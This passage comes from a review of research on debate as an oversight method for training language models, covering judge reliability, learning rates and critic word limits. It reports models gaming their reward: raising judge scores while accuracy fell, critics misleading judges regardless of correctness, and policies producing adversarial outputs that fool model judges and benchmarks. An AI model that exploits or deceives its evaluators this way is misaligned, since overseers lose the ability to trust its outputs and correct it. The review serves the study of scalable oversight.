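| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The difference between debate and the baseline was larger after the peak. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts correlated less and less with the correct ones. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Averaging eight verdicts did not prevent this. With debate, the judge's reliability stayed roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. This matters for questions without known answers, because developers can't tell when to stop training.

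Several features of the design limit what we can conclude. There were only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also lowered the learning rate by a factor of four for debate, and only half of each debate batch trained the player that writes solutions. That player had therefore trained less than in the baseline after the same number of steps, which could explain part of the delay in exploiting the judge.

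Debate and the baseline used different learning rates, but this difference doesn't affect a comparison between two kinds of debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge then became unreliable sooner, but letting the first player answer the critique slowed the decline. With this extra turn, accuracy was nearly as high as in debate with the stronger judge.

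In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent study in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

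Rewards affected the players' behavior more than instructions did. After training, a critic prompted to confirm correct solutions attacked them as often as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. A first player prompted to give wrong answers still reached a peak accuracy similar to that of a player with the normal prompt.

The judge's errors may not be independent across questions. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used only 20% of the training problems, and the model's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that the judge makes similar exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training does not have to find a new error for every question, as it would in the example with independent errors.

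#### Better judges and better critics

A more capable judge may only change which errors the players find. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored much higher with a separate "gold-standard" judge, but did so by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark with a model judge. A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that the first was right.

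Without training, whether debate helps depends on how capable the models are. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Debate did better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. Kenton and colleagues cite a related condition from the same group's paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

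However, a critic can know the right verdict and still struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its verdict.

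Protocols with stronger guarantees face similar problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts with checkable answers. They set the rewards to match the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives.

Nearly all of these experiments use a model as the judge, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used three-round debates in which each debater had to defend an assigned statement and could not concede. Human judges corrected their judgments in these debates, but weaker AI models did not. Replacing human judges with a model trained to predict their verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, may therefore lose some of the benefit of debate.
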